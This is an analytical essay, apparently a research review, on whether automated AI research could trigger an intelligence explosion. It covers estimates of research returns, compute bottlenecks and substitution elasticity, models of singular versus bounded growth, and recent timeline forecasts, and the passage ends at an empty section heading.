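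Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, so it is a poor guide to a typical year. But the 9% that Tadepalli includes seems too pessimistic for this purpose, because it leaves out the Transformer, which would also have been a big improvement with a fixed amount of compute.

The MIT results extrapolate from models thousands of times smaller than those at the frontier, so a small error in how quickly LSTMs improve with compute would change the estimate of 352 considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune Transformers at large scale, while hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

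Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues thought. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold, rather than twofold, and both found that it grows with compute. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains that some studies find smaller gains because mixture-of-experts and dense models need very different amounts of data per active weight, so a comparison that doesn't use the best ratio for each will underestimate the difference. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

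### Davidson's recalculation at constant compute

Davidson agrees that algorithms of this kind make an intelligence explosion less likely, but in his November 2026 reply he argues the effect is probably small, because AI companies don't compare their latest models with LSTMs. He guesses they compare them with their own models from no more than a year earlier.

He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It calculates from the scaling curve for its 2025 algorithms that they would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, and concludes that its algorithms have become about 3.3 times as efficient.

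This overstates the gain available on fixed chips, because the new algorithms also benefited from a larger training run. In Davidson's correction, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and the 2025 amount of compute, 10^25 operations. It then works out how much compute the 2025 algorithms would have needed to match this smaller model. If they would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

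The correction is modest because training compute only tripled between the two models. In a comparison that spans a decade, compute may have grown a million-fold, and an algorithm from the first year gets credit for all that growth. With yearly comparisons, last year's algorithms are part of both the old recipe and the new one, so their growing advantage cancels out. If the company measured its progress every three months, each comparison would involve fewer new algorithms and less growth in compute, and the overstatement would be roughly a quarter as large.

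However, going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers the growth rate, and therefore r, by 24%, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.91. Davidson's numbers are only illustrative, but with so many estimates close to 1, a correction of that size could decide whether r is above or below 1. The correction would matter much less if the rumours he mentions of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies are true. With staff growing 2.4-fold, tenfold gains imply an r of 2.6, which would still be about 2 after the same correction.

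Davidson's argument also doesn't make the published estimates reliable, because those for language models mostly rely on data from many years and many developers, where the bias is largest. Only the companies can do his recalculation, and he wants them to publish the results. He and James Tillman make the same request in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

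Even if perfect measurements showed that the 2026 algorithms perform well at the 2025 scale, the company may have needed larger experiments to discover them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past inventions, which found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Researchers can easily miss an idea in small tests if its advantage appears only in large models, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would constantly face this problem.

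Scale-dependent algorithms could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought suggests that each level of compute can be thought of as opening its own pool of possible inventions. If companies build far larger data centres before they automate research, the AI researchers may start with a pool that people have barely explored. Past rates of progress would then be a poor guide in either direction. This is a reasonable warning about extrapolation, but there is no evidence yet that the later pools are richer.

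### Better data and borrowed progress

The usual measures of algorithmic efficiency also include improvements in training data. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI likewise thinks most software progress may come from data quality.

Estimates of the gain from better training data vary a lot. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of datasets that claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset, although most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. Forethought also cites a paper that found that filtering out poor text helps small training runs but doesn't help very large ones. If so, small experiments would exaggerate the value of better data, whereas they underestimate the value of Transformers.

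The estimate of r depends on who produced the data. Companies pay outside experts to write problems and solutions, and a count of AI researchers leaves these experts out. If spending on them has grown faster than the research staff, the usual calculation overestimates r, because it attributes to researchers progress that the experts' work made possible. AI systems might be able to write the data themselves, and then the same improvements would be available during an intelligence explosion.

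Copying causes a similar error. A developer can train a cheap model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and get much of the benefit without repeating the research. This is a particular concern for the estimate Tadepalli weights most heavily, because it uses the prices of open-weight models, whose makers may have learned from more advanced competitors. Adjusting for cheaper hardware doesn't remove the error. According to Tadepalli, cutting the cost of running a model tenfold through distillation or longer training takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute, so the saving isn't simply a gain from better algorithms.

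Suppose a company's efficiency doubles 1.4 times a year and its staff doubles once, so that r appears to be 1.4. If half of those gains came from copying other companies, its own research would account for only 0.7 doublings a year. The company could keep catching up at the old pace for a while, but once it took the lead it would have nobody to copy. Counting researchers across the whole industry would avoid this error, because the total would include the people who made the original discoveries. But it would also include many people whose work never reaches a frontier model.

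## Whether more research labour can make up for limited computing power

Most estimates of r treat researchers as the only input to research, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a company automates its research in January and by February has the equivalent of a hundred times as many researchers, with roughly the same number of chips. It can propose and code experiments a hundred times as fast, but most of them will have to wait for chips.

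Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents this objection as an exchange between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic says that machine learning is empirical, so nobody can work out from first principles what will succeed. The believer answers that plentiful researchers would get far more out of each experiment, and that progress would stay very fast even after they had made experiments as efficient as possible. The sceptic replies that ideas keep getting harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last, and progress must slow once researchers can't make experiments more efficient.

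AI systems that do research also need chips, which makes the shortage worse because those chips can't run experiments at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding inside the company grew 100-fold in six months.

### How far extra labour goes

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one input can replace another. The usual production function for two inputs is

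research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

The table shows how much research effort grows if compute stays fixed, both inputs have equal weight, and only labour increases.

| σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Ceiling |
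|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times the effort | 250,000 times | None |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | None |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is below 1, the scarcer input limits research progress, however many researchers there are and however fast they think. Duplicated work would lower all these figures further.

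Epoch AI once used a σ of 0.7 to argue that a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. That figure comes from a study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval. Forethought reports that economists' estimates for various industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, but objects that they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Using them to predict the effect of a millionfold increase is a large extrapolation, and factories have no equivalent of testing an idea on a small model first.

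The value of σ also changes the condition for an intelligence explosion on fixed chips (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of research effort feeds back into the loop, so r multiplied by that share must exceed 1. With equal weights, r would have to exceed 2, which is above the central estimate for language models. If σ is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually stop making a difference, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

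### What AI companies bought as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu were also the first to try to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected figures for DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Their main regressions have 27 observations, one for each company in each year, although the years they list add up to 25.

Their method infers σ from how companies respond to prices. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 0, a cost-conscious company keeps the same amount of compute per researcher, because extra compute would be useless without extra people. If σ is 1, it doubles its compute per researcher and divides its budget as before. If σ is 2.58, it buys six times as much. The equation is

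ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

and σ is the slope of the line through the data.

In the baseline version, the estimated slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are easy substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, which is its research compute divided by the compute for a frontier training run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

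The two versions disagree because chips got cheaper while frontier training runs got bigger. If the price of an operation falls to a tenth of what it was and the largest training run grows a thousandfold, an experiment the size of a frontier run becomes a hundred times more expensive. Meanwhile, companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If we measure compute in operations, they are buying more of something that got cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. But if the unit is a frontier-sized experiment, its price has risen and companies are spending more on it anyway, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

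In the second version, better algorithms don't ease the compute limit. They increase the effective compute for experiments and for the frontier training run by the same proportion, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
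| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. That seems too favourable to the baseline, because 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold of 1. The estimate of 1.49 has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out a value below 1 either.

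The data on research compute are the biggest weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate by Josh You, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10%. An error in the assumed ratio could bias the baseline estimate only if the true ratio changed over time.

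The assumption is a bigger problem for the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The estimate of σ then depends entirely on changes in headcount, and can't show what companies do when they can run more or fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements and salary websites.

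Cunningham and colleagues (2026), who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, which is fair. The study is more useful for showing that the dispute depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider this question unsettled. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but scaling laws already let researchers extrapolate from very small runs.

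The past ten years are evidence against the most extreme answer, a σ of zero. Forethought points out that frontier training runs have grown much faster over that period than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If σ were zero, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, but it didn't. This is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.8, because the growing number of researchers could then have made up for some of the lost experiments.

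### Getting more from the same chips

Choosing experiments better can save compute. In *TasteVal*, the AI under test decides which experiments to try and a separate coding agent implements and runs them, with a shared budget of 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The AI's skill can be expressed as a compute multiplier, which measures how much compute its judgement is worth. This multiplier has grown rapidly in recent times, which suggests that AI labour can replace some compute.

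Other savings have been modest. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an automated research system that uses part of its computing budget for planning. Across six tasks, the system made 112 attempts, 29% fewer than a rival system's 158, with comparable or better results. At that rate, the same number of attempts would cover about 1.4 times as many problems.

Weak researchers may not be limited by chips. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research tasks with an AI agent on faster chips, and the agent's average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes the result to the agent's poor experiment design. This is little evidence about better agents, because a researcher who wastes fewer experiments gains more from each additional chip.

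Smaller tests could save much more computing power. If a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run is informative enough, a company can do a thousand of them with the computing power of one frontier run. The Transformer's history suggests that some improvements appear only at scale, but that may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field found methods suited to large runs because companies kept enlarging their runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that make small runs more productive, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

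Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and train twice as many experimental models of a given quality. Doubling both inputs in the production function doubles research effort whatever σ is, so an explosion would again require only that r is above 1. The forum post *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* includes this feedback in its equations. It notes that σ describes how inputs combine at one moment, so a low σ doesn't determine whether accumulated ideas will make the same chips more productive over time.

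The sceptic can reply that the frontier also advances, so running twice as many experiments at last year's level of capability may do little to improve this year's model. The argument that experiments will need less compute therefore works only if researchers can keep learning from models well behind the frontier.

Forethought thinks abundant AI researchers could make up for limited computing power, partly by stopping unpromising runs early and optimising every part of the process. It finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers using today's chips would speed up progress less than tenfold, and doubts that the figure would be below thirtyfold. This implies a σ between about 0.83 and 1. Better researchers may also speed up progress more than additional ones would, which estimates from manufacturing don't capture. In a survey for another project, the median guess of eight AI researchers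 was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

Forethought argues that a σ of 0.83 and a σ of 1 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, so a shortage of chips would matter only late in an explosion. But under the production function, a thousandfold increase in labour already multiplies research effort by 32 when σ is 1 and by only 10 when it is 0.83. A tenfold increase would still be very large, so a dramatic early speed-up is possible even if σ is somewhat below 1.

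In 2025, Forethought very tentatively estimated a 10–40% chance of a software-only explosion despite compute bottlenecks. It defined this as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year, without more hardware.

### Slow judgement and complicated organisations

Other factors might slow AI progress even if chips were plentiful. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI will become central to building its successors, but friction will waste more and more of the added effort. He expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

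Lambert argues this partly on the grounds that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test text, whereas a leading model has to be good at many things at once. He thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together. In post-training, he says, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.

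Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. Someone who gets a lot out of three or four agents may struggle to find useful work for 30 or 40, and few people could think of 300 good tasks a day. METR's tests on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, also point to diminishing returns. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human labour held up much better, at around $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive.

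Research also depends on hunches and luck. In an earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert describes research as exploring data, building intuitions and sometimes launching a large run on little more than a feeling. While developing the model Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also improved its mathematics. An agent told to raise the mathematics score might never have tried that. He also cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's version of the argument that ideas get harder to find.

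People also decide who gets the chips. Lambert doubts that managers will give AI researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of computing power while every team is short of it, although he considers this a minor constraint compared with the others. Competition could weaken it further, since a company that restricted its AI researchers could fall behind one that didn't.

Lambert's argument depends on AI judgement staying well behind AI coding, and *TasteVal* gives some reason to doubt that it will. His 2025 essay also said that measured capabilities were improving but not accelerating, whereas time horizons have since been doubling faster. Still, he is probably right that a company can't add 10,000 agents and get 10,000 researchers' worth of progress. The usual model would represent much of this friction as a lower λ, and some of it as tasks that still need people.

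### Experiments on the researchers themselves

Historical data can't easily separate the effects of labour and compute, because the leading companies added both at once. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare the results. Whitfill and Wu were already planning randomised trials in 2025. Such trials would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

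The survey would be a poor way to estimate σ. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if it is 1, and 1.46-fold if it is 2. No manager could tell these apart, and a trial would need a great many teams to detect the difference. A hundredfold increase in labour would raise effort 2-fold, 10-fold or 30-fold for the same values of σ, and those differences would be easy to detect. Companies can increase a team's labour that much only by adding AI agents. The version of the trial with AI labour is therefore likely to be more informative as well as cheaper, although its results would apply only to agents as good as the ones tested.

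A separate experiment could test whether research needs near-frontier runs. A company would take a large number of improvements that looked promising in small models, retest them at several larger sizes, and record how often they still helped. Only a few companies could afford the largest sizes, but they probably already have much of the evidence in their records of ideas that worked in small tests and then failed in big ones.

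## How sharp an acceleration could be and what would end it

If AI takes over AI research and finds ways around the shortage of chips, progress will speed up, but the speed-up could take different forms. With a constant speed-up, progress would become, for example, ten times as fast and stay at that rate. Algorithmic efficiency that used to double once a year would double about every five weeks, and its graph on a logarithmic scale would still be a straight line, but a steeper one. Under super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises without limit, so the line keeps bending upwards. In a singularity, the curve in the mathematical model reaches infinity at a particular date.

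The table shows how many times something would double, if it used to double once a year.

| Path | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Constant tenfold speed-up | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Super-exponential: the nth doubling takes 1/n years | 1 | 3 | 82 | 12,366 |
| Singular: each doubling takes half as long as the last | 1 | Infinity | | |

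The constant speed-up stays ahead of this super-exponential path for more than four years, so a more explosive formula doesn't always mean faster progress over the next few years.

### Why the usual equation always ends in a singularity

Most recent models of the feedback loop make the rate of progress a power of the current level:

dA/dt = k × A^p

The equation for automated research on a fixed stock of chips has this form, and p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. In this model, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. If p is 1.1, that is 93% as long, so if the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into just under 15 years. For any p above 1, the doubling times shrink by a fixed ratio and therefore have a finite sum, so super-exponential growth in this model is always singular.

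Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result comes from the choice of a power law. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A × log A

The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But A never reaches infinity, because the growth rate rises so slowly that the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n as long as the first, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no finite sum. (The third and fourth terms add up to more than a half, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on.) If A starts at 2, it reaches 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

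The general test uses the time that each small gain takes. If dA/dt = f(A), gaining a small amount dA takes dA / f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity if this integral is finite, provided that f(A) stays positive all the way up.

Ord thinks A log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the total grew, because they learned from one another. He admits that this gain could easily disappear if new ideas became at all harder to find or researchers duplicated any of one another's work. If progress were continuous, his counterexample would be little more than a curiosity.

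### Improvement comes in rounds

However, progress comes in steps. A better training method doesn't make the AIs doing the research smarter until a new model has been trained with it and put to work. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to go round, so the volume rises in steps that are usually too short to notice, whereas the steps in AI development can last months.

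If a quantity A starts at 1 and grows continuously at the rate A², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If it instead grows in rounds that each add A², it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes three million in the fifth round. This growth is extremely fast, but A stays finite because a finite number of rounds can only add a finite amount. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, there can be no singularity, however much each one adds.

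The generation time is the time needed to go once around the loop. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds before some date, so generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps. A singularity also requires A to grow without bound, but the amount added each round can shrink.

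A small difference in how quickly the rounds shorten can determine whether there is a singularity. If the nth round takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds fit into about 101 years, and A reaches infinity even if the nth round adds only 1/n. But in the second case, A would have gained only about 21 after nineteen years and a billion rounds, so whether a curve is singular can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

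Doubling times can't replace generation times in this test. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The average doubling time falls from three months in the first round to about three weeks in the fourth and keeps falling towards zero, but there is no singularity. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

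### How a minimum training time breaks the loop

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the same runaway speed-up that Yudkowsky later put to Kurzweil. In Ord's retelling, computing speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months and so on, becoming infinite after four years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec found that machines don't need to improve exponentially to go through infinitely many generations in a finite time. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 24 months, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

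Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because a new model has to finish training before it can help. Solomonoff's first five doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, so after four years the machines are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. From then on, speed doubles every three months, so growth is exponential, though still 16-fold a year.

Forethought also lists training time as a major obstacle and proposes using better algorithms to shorten it. Suppose a company splits each doubling of efficiency, making the next run about 30% shorter and using the rest of the gain to improve the model. If the first run takes three months and the company can repeat this forever, infinitely many runs fit into about ten months. Nobody expects this to continue forever, but a few shorter rounds could still add a lot of acceleration before runs reach their minimum length.

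Some loops are much faster than training, and others are much slower. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. He thinks an explosion might start from the exponential growth that human researchers produce, become super-exponential while rounds of improvement get shorter, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off.

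Adding researchers can't shorten every step. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory where robots build robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Similarly, many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they can't make a single long experiment finish much sooner.

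Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, objects that in the standard growth equation, every doubling of researchers raises the pace of progress by the same proportion, without end. Only so many researchers can usefully work in parallel at any time, and raising that limit also takes research. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard equation's results still hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer, or progress may only move to a higher growth rate and stay there.

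AI agents that do research should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. Nobody has measured how the limit changes after that. He proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger teams of agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

### What measurements can't settle

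A company's main measure of intelligence could grow at a steadily rising rate without ever becoming infinite. If it grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many people would conclude that it was heading for a singularity. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. It would be over 1,000 times its starting value after a year and about three trillion times after two.

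Conversely, a company could see each doubling take longer than the last and still be on a path to a singularity, because growth could speed up enough later to make up for the slow stretch. Ord warns that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve. He still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also want to know how p is changing and how much shorter the rounds can get.

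This is a serious problem for anyone who takes an estimate of r slightly above 1 as proof of a coming singularity. It matters less for forecasts of the next few doublings, which depend mostly on conditions close to those already measured. A regulator might reasonably act on such a forecast without knowing how the curve behaves in the long run.

### Ceilings

Even with very short rounds, progress must stop somewhere. The simplest way to add a ceiling to exponential growth is

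dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

When A is far below the ceiling K, growth is nearly exponential. The growth rate has halved by the time A reaches half of K, and A then levels off as it approaches K. Ord suggests that a similar damping term could end super-exponential growth. A ceiling far above today's systems would allow an enormous explosion, while a nearby one might stop it within months.

An intelligence explosion could stop well before it produces a perfectly rational being that knows everything. The best possible neural network may be much less efficient than a different kind of algorithm, and the best silicon chip may be far from what physics allows. The available training data may leave out whole areas of skill. The first system to start the explosion may also have a weakness that it can't repair.

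Work that a computer can't grade may also limit the acceleration. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current systems good at such work.

### Skills that AI researchers can't practise

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that automating AI research would quickly lead to general superintelligence. Reed's main argument is that an AI improving itself in an isolated data centre would get better and better at the tests available there, without becoming much better at running a company or designing drones for a real war. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

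The argument assumes that AI systems get good at what they practise. Programming is unusually easy to practise because code is text and the internet holds a vast amount of it. For most other work, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of people doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist.

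AI researchers could try to generate the missing practice themselves, but they would need to know whether success in a simulation meant success in reality. According to Reed, software project maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Commercial work is also hard to simulate because nobody knows what customers want until they can buy it. Reed concludes that companies would have to deploy AI across the economy to get the data they need, which takes time.

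An AI that learned new skills as fast as a talented person would get round much of this. Reed replies that the researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without testing the methods on a wide range of real problems. That seems too pessimistic. They could leave some existing subjects out of a model's training and see how quickly it learns them, though this would be an imperfect test for skills that leave no written record.

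Reed's argument is more convincing about how broad the gains would be than about how fast they would come. A computer can often check the results of AI research, such as a lower loss or a faster training run, so the loop could accelerate even if other skills lagged behind. The company also wouldn't need to isolate its data centre. It could sell each new model and learn from how customers used it, and highly capable AI researchers could help decide what data to collect.

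Reed cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had written that an intelligence explosion would need broad deployment. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected automated research to produce so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Patel drew partly on AI's progress in fields with checkable answers, the kind of evidence that Reed thinks doesn't carry over.

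### Forecasts of size and speed

In 2025, Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how many years of progress an explosion could fit into one. They modelled what happens once AI can do all AI research, assuming the number of chips stops growing. Their simulations varied the initial speed-up in software progress from 2-fold to 32-fold (median 8), r from 0.4 to 3.6 (median 1.2), and the limit on further gains in algorithmic efficiency from a million-fold to 10^16-fold. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%.

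A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, counting both chips and algorithms. If algorithms supplied about half of that progress, a year of software progress at eight times the recent speed would give about four years of progress in total, so a forecast with such a large initial speed-up has fairly moderate results.

The estimate of how much further efficiency could rise is the least reliable input. Davidson interviewed people about this limit, and later accepted that the real uncertainty was much wider than the simulations allowed. A wider range would make both the most dramatic outcomes and the disappointing ones more likely.

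The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives more weight to research taste. It first simulates the automation of coding, then the improvement of AI's research taste to the level of the best human researcher, and finally what happens when AI does all the research. It accounts for growth in chips and a limited supply of experiments.

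In what the group calls a "taste-only singularity", better research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's boost to research take less time than the last. This happened in 38% of simulations. With median settings, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone would not sustain the acceleration.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, estimated a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year and a 60% chance within three years. The model's simulations gave 26% and 43%. Lifland raised the figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy, and because AI researchers could turn to work that needs fewer experiments. Superintelligence here means an AI that outperforms the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks, by twice the margin by which they outperform the median professional.

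Forecasts of when the process starts are less stable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, which controls whether time horizons grow super-exponentially, could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added ways to estimate the date from revenue or from how much AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They prefer the second, which extrapolates the speed-up minus one. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast, successive doublings of the extra 0.5 would make that 2, 3 and 5 times.

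The revised model soon proved to have badly underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be making overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, the speedup the forecasters then inferred from METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, kept only the simulations that matched this figure. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace all human AI researchers was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027.

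All the forecasters now expect such an AI in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of an AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. The February date is less reliable than the others because it comes from unusual runs of a model that had just failed a test. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that the AI researcher arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

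An earlier start doesn't necessarily mean a sharper acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that full automation is closer, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow, and calls an explosion "far from inevitable". AI labour has already sped up research considerably without running out of chips for experiments. This rules out the most severe bottlenecks, but others could still appear later, when there is far more labour for the same chips.

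METR's simpler model has eight parameters and deliberately cautious assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. Spread evenly over nine years, that range is roughly twofold to sixfold growth a year, which is close to current estimates of algorithmic progress. Gains this large could therefore come within a decade even from growth near today's rates.

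### A tenfold speed-up without a singularity

Ord considers the case where AI makes progress ten times as fast and the curve otherwise keeps its old shape. Each year would then bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade. The gain from GPT-4o to o3, which represents about 17 months of progress at the pace since 2024, would take seven weeks. If a company released a model every three months, each would be ahead of the last by what used to be two and a half years of progress, so people would have fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems.

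A rival three months behind is a close competitor today, but if both companies sped up tenfold, a three-month gap would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Ord expects this to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

AI could also speed up research on making AI safe, but Ord expects it to speed up the growth of dangerous capabilities more. Some protective work would be particularly hard to accelerate because it depends on people reaching agreement. If AI progress became ten times faster, a parliament that took two years to pass a law on AI would see twenty years' worth of progress in that time.

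## What has been measured inside AI companies

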